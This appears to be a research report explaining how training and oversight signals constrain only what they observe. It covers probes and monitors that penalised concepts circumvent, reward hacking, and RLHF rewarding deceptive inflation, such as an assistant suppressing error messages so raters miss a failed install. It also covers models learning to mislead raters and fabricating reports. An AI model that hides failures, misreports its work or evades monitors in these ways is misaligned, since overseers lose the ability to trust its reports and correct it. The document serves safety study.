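# Oversight signals that constrain only the observable part of an AI system

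## What a training signal constrains and what it leaves free

Developers steer an AI system with signals computed from the parts of it they can observe, such as a mark for a correct answer, a person's rating of a reply, or a detector's score for deception. The *monitored signal* is the quantity that a training or oversight process measures. Developers usually want to control something the signal doesn't measure directly, such as whether the answer was honest or whether the system cheated to get it. The difference between what the signal measures and what developers want it to control has no established name, so this report calls it the *monitored-signal gap*. The gap can be zero when developers build the monitor and grow later, because training changes the whole system while the signal constrains only part of it.

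Nearly all current systems are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. For a given input the network computes intermediate numbers at each layer, its *activations*, and from the last layer an output. To train it, developers write down a loss, a single number for how wrong the output is, and run gradient descent. A procedure called backpropagation works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient, and each weight then moves a small step against its own rate:

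new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The cycle repeats on fresh examples. Each gradient usually comes from a small sample of the data, so every step is somewhat noisy. The update depends only on the loss. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that training therefore does not favor either of two internal features that lower the loss equally well.

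Often nobody can write down the right output in advance, so developers use reinforcement learning. The model produces attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training then makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. For chat models, the scoring rule is often a *reward model*, a second network that developers train on human preferences. Its scores do not always match the quality of the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case: if informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. *Reward hacking* is the general term for obtaining high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what its designers intended. Many recent models also write a *chain of thought* (CoT), which is reasoning text that comes before the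 answer.

A *monitor* is any detector that watches a model for a behaviour. It may be a person, another model that reads the CoT, or a *probe*, which is a small classifier that detects a concept such as deception from the activations. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, with fixed weights that define a direction in activation space, and treats a high sum as a sign of the concept. Researchers often grade detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the available evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats it as a property of both the monitor and the model, since a better monitor extracts more from the same evidence and some models leave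 clearer evidence than others.

Developers can use a probe's score in training either as part of the loss or as a reward. If it is in the loss, the gradient passes through the probe into the activations, and the update directly changes how the model represents a given text. If it is a reward, the score is just a number attached to a finished attempt, and the update changes which attempts become likely. The activations can still shift when the score is a reward, as Fel and colleagues note, because the weights that produce them keep changing.

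### Systems that a signal cannot tell apart

Let o(s) be everything the signal registers about a system s, and let f be the rule that turns this observation into feedback, f(o(s)). If systems A and B give the same observation, so that o(A) = o(B), they receive the same feedback whatever f is. If observations vary by chance, two systems with the same distribution of observations receive the same expected feedback. Making f stricter or weighting it more heavily therefore cannot distinguish the two systems, which would require observing something that differs between them.

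The signal does not favour A or B, but the starting weights, the other terms in the loss and the quirks of the optimiser can, so training may end at one more often than the other.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the argument with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. Some sequences of actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The developers train a "reporter" to answer questions about the vault, using scenes that are easy enough for people to label correctly. One possible reporter translates what the AI's prediction model has inferred into human terms, while another predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers on the easy scenes, so their loss is identical. They differ when the tampering is good enough to fool the viewer, which is the case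 the developers wanted a reporter for. Christiano and colleagues think it is not obvious which of the two gradient descent would find. If the labels contain human mistakes, however, training favours the reporter that imitates the viewer, because it reproduces those mistakes.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this into theorems. Its model is a causal diagram in which the training objective can depend only on variables that the developers observe, so no arrow runs from a hidden fact to the reward. The paper defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. If the evaluator is right throughout training but wrong in some situation outside it, a training strategy that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce one that reproduces the evaluator's verdicts instead of an honest one. If the evaluator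 makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent reproduces them.

The title is rather stronger than the result for a perfect evaluator, which rules out certainty but does not show how often the bad outcome would occur. The word "indifferent" also leaves room for strategies that favour honesty on other evidence. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods, which look at a model's internals.

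The same limit applies to testing a finished model. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls two hypotheses about a model behaviourally equivalent under a test if they give the same probability to every dataset the test could produce. No decision rule that uses only those data can tell them apart. To show that such cases exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to comply when the prompt openly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt conveys the same thing implicitly. Because the model was deliberately trained to do this, it shows that such cases are possible but not how common they are. Behavioural tests are still informative, since an observed violation rules out every hypothesis under which it could not have happened.

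Two older ideas, underspecification and Goodhart's law, address much of this question. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data, much as one equation in two unknowns has many solutions. They found that changing only the random seed could produce predictors that behaved differently under stress tests. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical link between a goal and the proxy for it. Further optimisation may then be useless for the goal or harmful to it, depending, according to El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, on how often the proxy errs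 by a very large amount.

### A forbidden total with one visible part

Two numbers are enough to watch a monitored-signal gap open. Let the forbidden quantity be a total, u + v. The task rewards a total of 10, and the monitor penalises only u:

loss = (u + v − 10)² + u²

One can think of u as the strength of a forbidden concept along the direction that a probe reads, and v as its strength along some other direction. Training starts at u = 10, v = 0, where u equals the total, so the monitor measures the total exactly.

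The gradient for u is 2(u + v − 10) + 2u, and for v it is 2(u + v − 10). At the start, these are 20 and 0. With a step size of 0.1, u drops by 2 and v does not change, which gives (8, 0). Now u + v is 2 below the total the task rewards, the gradients are 12 and −4, and the next step gives (6.8, 0.4).

| Step | u | v | Total u + v | Monitor's penalty u² | Task error (u + v − 10)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
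| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 64 | 4 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 46.24 | 7.84 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0.96 | 6.96 | 36 | 9.24 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 9.78 | 9.92 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| End point | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

For the first three steps the penalty appears to work, and the total falls to 6.96. From the fourth step on, v grows faster than u shrinks, and the total climbs back to its starting value. At that end point the monitor reads zero and the loss is also zero, so training no longer changes the numbers.

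A heavier penalty does not help, because the loss still has its minimum at u = 0, v = 10 even if u² is multiplied by a thousand. If the monitor had measured the whole total T, the penalty would have conflicted with the task. The loss would then be (T − 10)² + T², which is lowest at T = 5, and a penalty nine times as heavy would bring T down to 1. Penalising only u removes this conflict, so both terms can reach zero together, and a developer who watched only the loss would see no problem.

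*Circumvention* is a change produced by training that leaves the penalised behaviour or concept in place but undetected by the monitor. When the concept has moved to a different direction in the activations, as it seems to have with v, the circumvention is a *re-encoding*. A *refitted probe*, which is a new probe trained on the model after this change, would detect the total in v, while the original probe would still report zero. If only the refitted probe detects the concept, the concept has moved. If neither probe does, the concept may be gone, or it may survive in a form that this type of probe cannot detect.

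### How the unobserved part moves

Without the task term, the loss is just u², which doesn't depend on v. Exact gradient descent therefore leaves v at 0 while u shrinks, and the total falls to zero. Monitoring only part of the quantity is enough here because no other term in the loss favors a larger total.

But nothing holds v in place either. Suppose each update also adds an independent random error, with a typical size of 0.1, to each number. The penalty keeps u within a few tenths of zero, but the errors in v accumulate, so after 10,000 updates v will typically be about 10 away from where it started.

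*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyzes drift in a network that learns to reproduce its input, where the only noise comes from the random choice of the next training example. Rotating the hidden layer's activations and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the output unchanged, so a surface of weight settings shares the same lowest loss. Training corrects movement off that surface but not along it, so movement along it accumulates as a random walk. The internal representation slowly rotates while performance stays stable. In a language model, researchers can measure *representation drift*, the change in a probe's score on the same text when the trained model's activations replace the original model's. That change alone does not reveal its cause. OpenAI lists drift from gradient noise among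 the ways reinforcement learning might make a chain of thought harder to monitor, though it found no material loss of monitorability in the two large training runs it examined.

With the task term back in the loss, v moves for a different reason. The penalty contributes nothing to v's gradient, but it lowers u, which makes the total fall short of 10. The task term then raises v by a fifth of the shortfall at every step until the total reaches 10. Fel and colleagues derive the same behaviour for a small network, in which a concept blocked along one direction grows back along another that is useful for the task.

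The penalty can also move v directly if both numbers depend on a shared parameter. Let u = p and v = 5 − p/2, and keep only u² in the loss, with no task term and no noise. Starting from p = 10, gradient descent takes p to 8 and then 6.4, so v rises from 0 to 1, then 1.8, and eventually 5. If the network computed v as p/2 − 5 instead, the same penalty would send v to −5. When feedback changes a part of the system that it doesn't measure, the effect is called *spillover*. Whether spillover helps or harms depends on how the parts share their parameters. A language model writes its CoT and its answer with the same weights, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that feedback on outputs alone can hide bad behaviour in the CoT from a monitor.

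None of these movements requires intent. In the examples, two numbers follow an update rule, and v ends up at 10 because the loss is lower there. Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention" to the more common "obfuscation" because "obfuscation" suggests a wish to conceal. Manheim and Garrabrant list four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and only the adversarial one needs an agent with its own goals. A capable model might also act adversarially, but a monitor's failure is not by itself evidence that it did.

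## Reward functions and raters that miss part of the outcome

OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by showing people video of its attempts and asking which looked better. The hand learned to stop between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

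Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had scaled up the method behind this, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A reward model assigns a number to every moment, and the totals for the two clips, R₁ and R₂, give the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first:

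P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Training fits the reward model to the raters' choices while adjusting the robot's *policy*, the rule that selects its actions, to get a high predicted reward. Giving the reward model the exact position of every joint would probably not have exposed the fake grasp, because the model was trained to match choices that raters had made from the video.

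In the same experiments, the reward also left out strain on the robot's joints. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because raters can't see torques in a video clip. The grasping task had a different problem, because its reward covered the right outcome but relied on people who misjudged whether it had happened. There is now a separate theory for each problem.

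### Rewards that leave something out

Economists studied a version of the omission problem long before reward models existed. Their standard theory had trouble explaining why employment contracts so often specify fixed wages instead of paying for output. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation based on employees who have several tasks. For example, an employer may be able to count a technician's repairs but only discover how careful they were when a machine breaks down a year later. If the employer pays a bonus per repair, the technician loses money by taking time to be careful, so they have a reason to rush, and a bigger bonus makes that reason stronger. A fixed wage removes it. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their model can therefore explain fixed wages even when good output measures are available and employees respond strongly to incentive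 pay.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the same kind of problem for a designer and an AI system. In the model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and people's utility rises when any of them rises. Each attribute uses some of a common resource, which limits how much of everything there can be, and each has a minimum value. The designer gives the system a proxy utility that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to raise that proxy.

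Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. To prove this, suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor. The system could lower it a little and use the resource this frees to increase an attribute the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1 each and stay equal, that diversity and well-being start at 7 each and stay equal, and that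 no attribute can fall below 0.

| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Budget used | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 100 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 100 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.5 | 2.78 | 100 | 13 | 18.57 |
| 7 | 1 | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 100 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout the table. True utility rises with it for the first half, then falls below its starting value. Stopping halfway would have been best, but the proxy alone doesn't show where that point is.

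An omitted attribute at its floor need not be a disaster, though. If utility were a + b and the constraint were a + b ≤ 10, the system could sacrifice b for a forever and the total would stay at 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. If the set is not compact for some level, at least one incomplete proxy avoids this unlimited loss.

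The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. The more of an attribute there already is, the less utility another unit of the resource adds, so a trade that raises utility at first eventually lowers it. The theorem's strong conclusion depends partly on strong assumptions. Every attribute must compete for the resource, so the theorem doesn't cover an omitted attribute that increases along with a measured one without using more of the resource. The loss can also be very large only if the attributes' floors are very low. In the table, where the floors are 0, utility falls less than 2 points below its starting value.

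### Holding the rest still, or changing the reward

One remedy in the paper is to forbid the system from changing any attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, as long as the proxy values its own attributes correctly. In the table's starting state, diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units, so the rule prevents harm but leaves revenue and quality at 1 each and utility at 16. The rule would do better if some of the budget were unused, but someone would still have to build a system that avoids changing a large set of unlisted attributes.

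The other remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. In the example, this is 1/(2 × the attribute's value), which starts at 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. A proxy built from the most sensitive attributes improves true utility for a while, but a person must replace the proxy or stop the system before the ranking of sensitivities changes. In the example, that point comes when each attribute has a value of 5, where all four sensitivities are 0.1 and utility is at its maximum.

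This guarantee depends on assumptions about the system. A system could raise its proxy by destroying diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and if the designer must guard against that, the best worst-case policy is to switch the system off immediately. The paper therefore assumes an efficient system, which lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only when the freed resource goes to one the proxy includes. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the interval between checks, and must not obstruct the person who wants to change its reward. In theory, combining the remedies gives the best result. At each check, the designer puts the most and the least sensitive attributes into the proxy, and the system holds the others fixed. Trading revenue against diversity brings both to 5 and utility to 18, and trading quality against well-being then raises utility to 20.

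Repeated revision already had some practical support in 2017. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the resulting policy sometimes avoided losing points without scoring any, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same events. Gathering feedback throughout training prevented this kind of behavior. But a program generated the comparisons in that test from the game's true score, so each revision used correct information. The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model likewise sees the complete state at every check.

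*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats a designer, a reward model and an AI agent as an instance of the multitask problem in economics. Designers have an advantage that employers rarely have. Because a reward model's structure is known and often differentiable, they can calculate in advance which qualities training will distort and in which direction. The paper's result about tools is less encouraging. If each new tool creates new combinations with the old ones, the qualities that need checking multiply faster than the checks. With five checks per tool, ten tools have enough checks to cover all 45 pairs, but a hundred tools have only 500 checks for 4,950 pairs. The paper concludes that coverage falls towards zero, but it takes the combinatorial growth as an axiom. A check on the final result can cover many combinations at once, so the forecast depends on how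 often such checks exist.

### Raters who see part of what happened

Most early theory of RLHF assumed that the rater sees everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens otherwise. Let s be the full sequence of events while an AI works, and let G(s) be its *return*, the total reward it deserves. A rater with a full view prefers s to another sequence s′ with probability

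P(s preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(s) − G(s′))))

where β measures how reliably the rater picks the better one. With enough comparisons one can work back from these probabilities to the difference in return between any two sequences. That fixes G up to an added constant, which makes no difference to which policy is best.

A rater with a partial view sees an observation o, such as a log file, and has a belief B(s′ | o) about which sequences might lie behind it. The rater judges o by its average return under that belief. An RLHF system that wrongly assumes a full view attributes this judgement to what really happened. If each sequence always produces the same observation, the system learns

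G_obs(s) = the sum over all s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′), where o is what s looks like

and trains the policy to maximise the average of G_obs, its apparent return.

The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't, and the *underestimation error* is the reverse. Lang and colleagues use averages of these errors to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

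- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return.

Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. "Deceptive" refers to a rater's false belief that raises the policy's score, and the definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

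If RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly optimal, and would not choose the truly optimal policy, the preferred policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the optimal one. This is because apparent return minus true return equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The preferred policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the optimal policy, so this difference is larger for it, which means its overestimation is higher or its underestimation is lower.

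### A hidden installation error

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install the software package CUDA, which needs them. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. Working drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and when the log ends after the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure and that it never tried to install CUDA.

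| What happened | What the log contains | True return | Return the rater infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers, then CUDA success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | Drivers, then an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error suppressed | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA not attempted | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |

Trying openly has an average return of (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5, which the rater estimates correctly. Trying with errors suppressed has a true average of (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but the rater estimates it as (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. RLHF therefore selects suppression, which the rater overestimates by 1.5 on average. Trying openly looks better only if the rater is suspicious enough to believe that the probability of a short log concealing a failure is above 5/(5 + r), which is 5/6 in this case. In Lang and colleagues' simulations, trained policies switched at exactly the threshold this formula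 gives.

A rater's suspicion can also cause problems when CUDA is unlikely to install. Suppose the chance of success is 0.1 and the rater's suspicion is 0.9. The best policy is then to stop after installing the drivers, for a true return of 1, but the rater, seeing only a short log, estimates the return at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with any errors left visible has an average return of −2.5, and the rater's estimate averages the same. In this case of overjustification, RLHF prefers this attempt, which usually fails, because a visible failure shows the rater that the assistant hasn't hidden one.

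### What a correct model of the rater leaves open

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF falsely assumes the rater saw everything, so Lang and colleagues also tested a version that was given the rater's exact belief B. They used a simulated rater and four settings of two installation examples. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings, while the version given B found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck because, according to the theory, the feedback in that setting was not enough to identify the best policy.

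The remaining difficulty has the same form as the earlier argument about systems that give identical observations. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, feedback on that log reveals only their average return, 11. That average is consistent with a return of 11 in both cases, but also with 111 for success with errors suppressed and −89 for ordinary success. A system that inferred the second pair would learn to suppress errors, and no number of further comparisons would correct it.

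In general, feedback cannot detect a change to the return function if, for every observation, the change averages to zero under the rater's beliefs. Some of these changes are impossible, because a return is a sum of rewards for individual states and the same state occurs in many sequences. In Lang and colleagues' other example, where the assistant installs Python and then perhaps the library NumPy, this requirement rules out all of them, so the feedback determines the return up to a constant. Small mistakes about the rater's beliefs then cause only small mistakes in the return. Where ambiguity remains, a return function that fits the feedback perfectly can produce a worse policy than standard RLHF does. No one knows a real rater's beliefs exactly, and they differ between people.

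### An experiment with people, and a challenge to it

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real raters to test whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing when no one has designed the training to produce deception. In one task, the model answered multiple-choice questions, cut down to two options each, about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

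For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2-7B against two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of this task and one to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule agreed with raters' verdicts about as well as raters agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters).

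Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 items per task, without knowing which model had produced them. The readers had three minutes per question, far too little to read the whole passage carefully. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted, counting only items where both models were wrong.

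| Setting | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any setting. In the first row, raters did worse than chance after training. Less effort doesn't explain the change, because readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. After training, the arguments for wrong answers contained more persuasive invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Wrong programs became harder to read and passed more of the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved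 and false positives rose much less.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found that it did not support the original claims. According to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic.

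The experiment is therefore decent evidence that optimised outputs can fool careful people under time pressure, but poor evidence that standard RLHF produces such outputs. The run that rewarded true correctness does not settle the dispute, because it replaced the whole faulty reward and so cannot show whether the weakness was inherited from human judgement or introduced by a bug. The failed replication is limited too, since it covers only one of the three settings. Chandna and colleagues also accept the broader claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and add that this has happened in production systems.

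*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) collects several simpler demonstrations of that broader claim. In one, a simulated overseer could not tell whether the AI had reached a diamond or a ghost, and its feedback trained the AI to approach the ghost. In another, a language model made an unfinished checklist look complete by altering a file without the evaluator's knowledge. Both cases used artificial evaluators with known blind spots, so the cause is clear, but they don't show how often real raters would be fooled. Raters can also reward a fault they do see, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

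*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares models from an early and a late stage of reinforcement learning. Researchers tested each model with two opposite beliefs about its supervision. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership demands that the task be finished. The researchers measured how often each model broke an explicit promise and how often it fabricated reports in a task about logs. On both tasks, the choice of belief made little difference for the early model but a much larger difference for the late one. Because the researchers planted these beliefs, the rates do not predict everyday dishonesty, but they do suggest that honesty came to depend more on what the model believed the grader would reward.

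### Better-informed raters and better-understood ones

The white lines in the robot's scene are still the simplest kind of fix, because they gave raters evidence to help tell a real grasp from a fake one. Lang and colleagues suggest a related but more demanding fix, which is to mix a few evaluations made with a full view into many made with a partial one. They also suggest letting raters question the AI about what they cannot see, though this requires the AI to answer truthfully, and how to ensure that is an unsolved problem.

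Raters can't observe consequences that haven't happened yet. Someone who rates laptop-buying advice minutes after receiving it has to guess how the laptop will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) argues that RLHF goes wrong wherever raters are seriously uncertain about the present state of the world or about the future. It proposes hindsight simulation, which shows raters simulated consequences before they give a rating.

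Raters' existing beliefs about the AI also matter. In the installation example, the result depended on how readily the rater suspected a hidden failure. Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested a related belief in a human study. They found that people's views of an agent's abilities significantly affect which behaviour they prefer, and that simple interventions shifted those views. This supports the assumption that ratings depend on beliefs about the agent, which developers can easily influence by telling raters more accurately what the agent can do. The paper's theory bounds how far the final policy can go wrong in terms of the mismatch between the rater's beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs.

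Lang and Forré try to use raters' mistaken beliefs instead of correcting them. If the rater approves of the robot hand because it seems to be gripping the ball, the approval is sound information about grasping, and the learning system should credit it to grasping. The earlier theory of Lang and colleagues required the rater to assign probabilities to entire sequences of events, which no one does. The newer theory describes behaviour by *features*, such as how firmly the hand holds the ball. The true return is the sum of each feature's actual strength multiplied by the value the rater places on it. The rater's judgement uses the same values, but with the strengths the rater believes the features have. Anyone who knows these believed strengths can infer the values from the rater's judgements and apply them to the actual strengths.

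This works fully only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. If the rater assumes in every clip that there is no strain on the joints, the value they place on strain never affects their judgements and cannot be inferred from the feedback. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the believed feature strengths, taken over all observations, linearly span the combinations that can really occur. An exact model of the rater isn't required. A richer set of features also works if it can be translated linearly into the rater's own features in a way that is consistent with the rater's beliefs, and they propose looking for such a set inside large pretrained models. No experiment has tested this proposal yet. The method also needs the actual feature strengths, so something other than the rater must determine whether the hand is holding the ball.

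*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) argues that such belief models have limited use in open-ended interactions because they depend on correct answers for the specific task or on measurable belief states. It instead treats the AI agent and its monitor as players in a game that the monitor can only partly observe.

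## Forbidding one concept in an image classifier

Human raters judge a model by its outputs. Developers can also look for a concept in the model's activations and penalise it there. Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, did this with an image classifier. The setting is simple enough to predict how training should change the forbidden concept and then measure the actual change.

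The classifier had to tell landbirds from waterbirds in composite images, each showing a bird on a land or water background. In the training images of the usual version of this benchmark, Waterbirds, bird and background have a correlation of 95%, according to *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), so some birds appear on the wrong background. Fel and colleagues built a version in which all 2,066 training images show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so the rules "go by the background" and "go by the bird" fit the labels equally well.

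For the test, they put 256 other birds on both backgrounds. Their main measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. A classifier that used only the background would score 0% on this measure, even though it would be perfectly accurate on the training data. Ordinary training produced a score of 51.6%.

The network was DINOv2, a pretrained vision model that turns each image into 384 numbers, followed by a small *readout* that turns those numbers into a prediction. To find the background in the activations, Fel and colleagues took 64 birds, showed each on water and on land, and subtracted the average activations for land from the average for water, which gives a direction called the *difference of means*. This method needs no labels for the type of bird, but the 128 paired images include birds on the wrong background, so they add information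 that the training set lacks.

### Containing a concept and depending on it

Fel and colleagues distinguish *expression*, what a model's activations or outputs contain, from *reliance*, what its output depends on. A program that screens résumés expresses gender without relying on it if its activations represent an applicant's gender but its score stays the same when only the gender changes. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request relies on recognising harm without expressing harm in its reply.

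For the birds, the aim was to end reliance on the background. Someone who looks only at the image and the answer can see that there is water in the picture but not whether the score depends on it, so the penalty has to use the model's own computation:

loss = task loss + λ × average of (influence of the background on the score)²

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and there are several ways to measure influence. Suppose the score is 2 × bird + 3 × background. The *Gradient* penalty uses the slope of the score along the background direction, which is 3 for every image. *Gradient × Input* multiplies that slope by the amount of background in the image, so an image with a background value of 0.5 gets 1.5. *Shuffle* replaces the image's background value with one from another image and measures how much the score changes. For a linear readout on fixed activations, all these measures are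 zero only if the background coefficient, here 3, becomes 0, and Fel and colleagues prove that they then lead to the same solutions.

Their experiments with a frozen encoder, in which only the readout could change, come close to this case. Every penalty brought worst-group accuracy above 94%, and the original probe detected the background as well as before. Methods that delete the background from the activations reached similar accuracy but reduced the original probe's detection to near chance. These results are the benign baseline because a frozen encoder cannot change how it represents the background.

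When the whole network could change, penalties at the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, and penalties at layer 9, an intermediate layer, raised it to between 85.9% and 93.8%. The method therefore worked on the behaviour the developers cared about. The original probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.98 under every penalty at layer 9. At the last layer, it stayed near 1.0 under Gradient and two variants that use random noise, but fell towards chance under the penalties that gave the highest accuracy.

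### Five levels of monitoring

Refitting a probe can show that a concept has moved. Fel and colleagues extend this check to five levels of monitoring, ordered by how much of the original probe a developer may replace.

| Level | Detector | What may differ from the original probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original probe, reused unchanged | Nothing |
| 2 | Refitted linear probe at the same layer | Direction |
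| 3 | Refitted nonlinear probe at the same layer | Direction and type of probe |
| 4 | Probe at another layer | Direction, type and layer |
| 5 | Detector in a separate model | Everything |

If both linear probes fail and the nonlinear one succeeds, the classifier still encodes the background, but in a form that no weighted sum of the activations can pick out. If a separate model finds the background by examining only the input or the output, that is not evidence about what the classifier represents, because the water is visible in the photograph whatever has happened inside the classifier.

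A concept that escapes even the nonlinear probe might still yield to a larger one, or to one that combines several layers.

### Why a deleted concept grows back

Deleting a direction outright is the limit of a very heavy penalty on it, and it is easier to analyse. Fel and colleagues work it out for a linear network with two layers. The input x has a bird feature and a background feature, both with mean 0 and variance 1 and, for now, independent of each other. The network computes

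z = Wx, then h = Pz, then ŷ = w · h

The encoder W produces the activations z, and each column of W is the direction that represents one input feature. The projection P removes the direction a, along which the encoder had been representing the background. The readout w computes the prediction ŷ from what remains.

Deleting a from the activations has the same effect on the output as deleting it from the readout's weights, so

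ŷ = w · PWx = (Pw) · Wx

If one entry of W, in row i and column j, rises slightly, ŷ rises by that amount times the ith entry of Pw times the jth input. Let δ = ŷ − y be the error and let the loss be half its square. Gradient descent then changes the encoder by

change in W = −step size × Pw × average(δx)ᵀ

and the background's column by

change in background column = −step size × average(δ × background) × Pw

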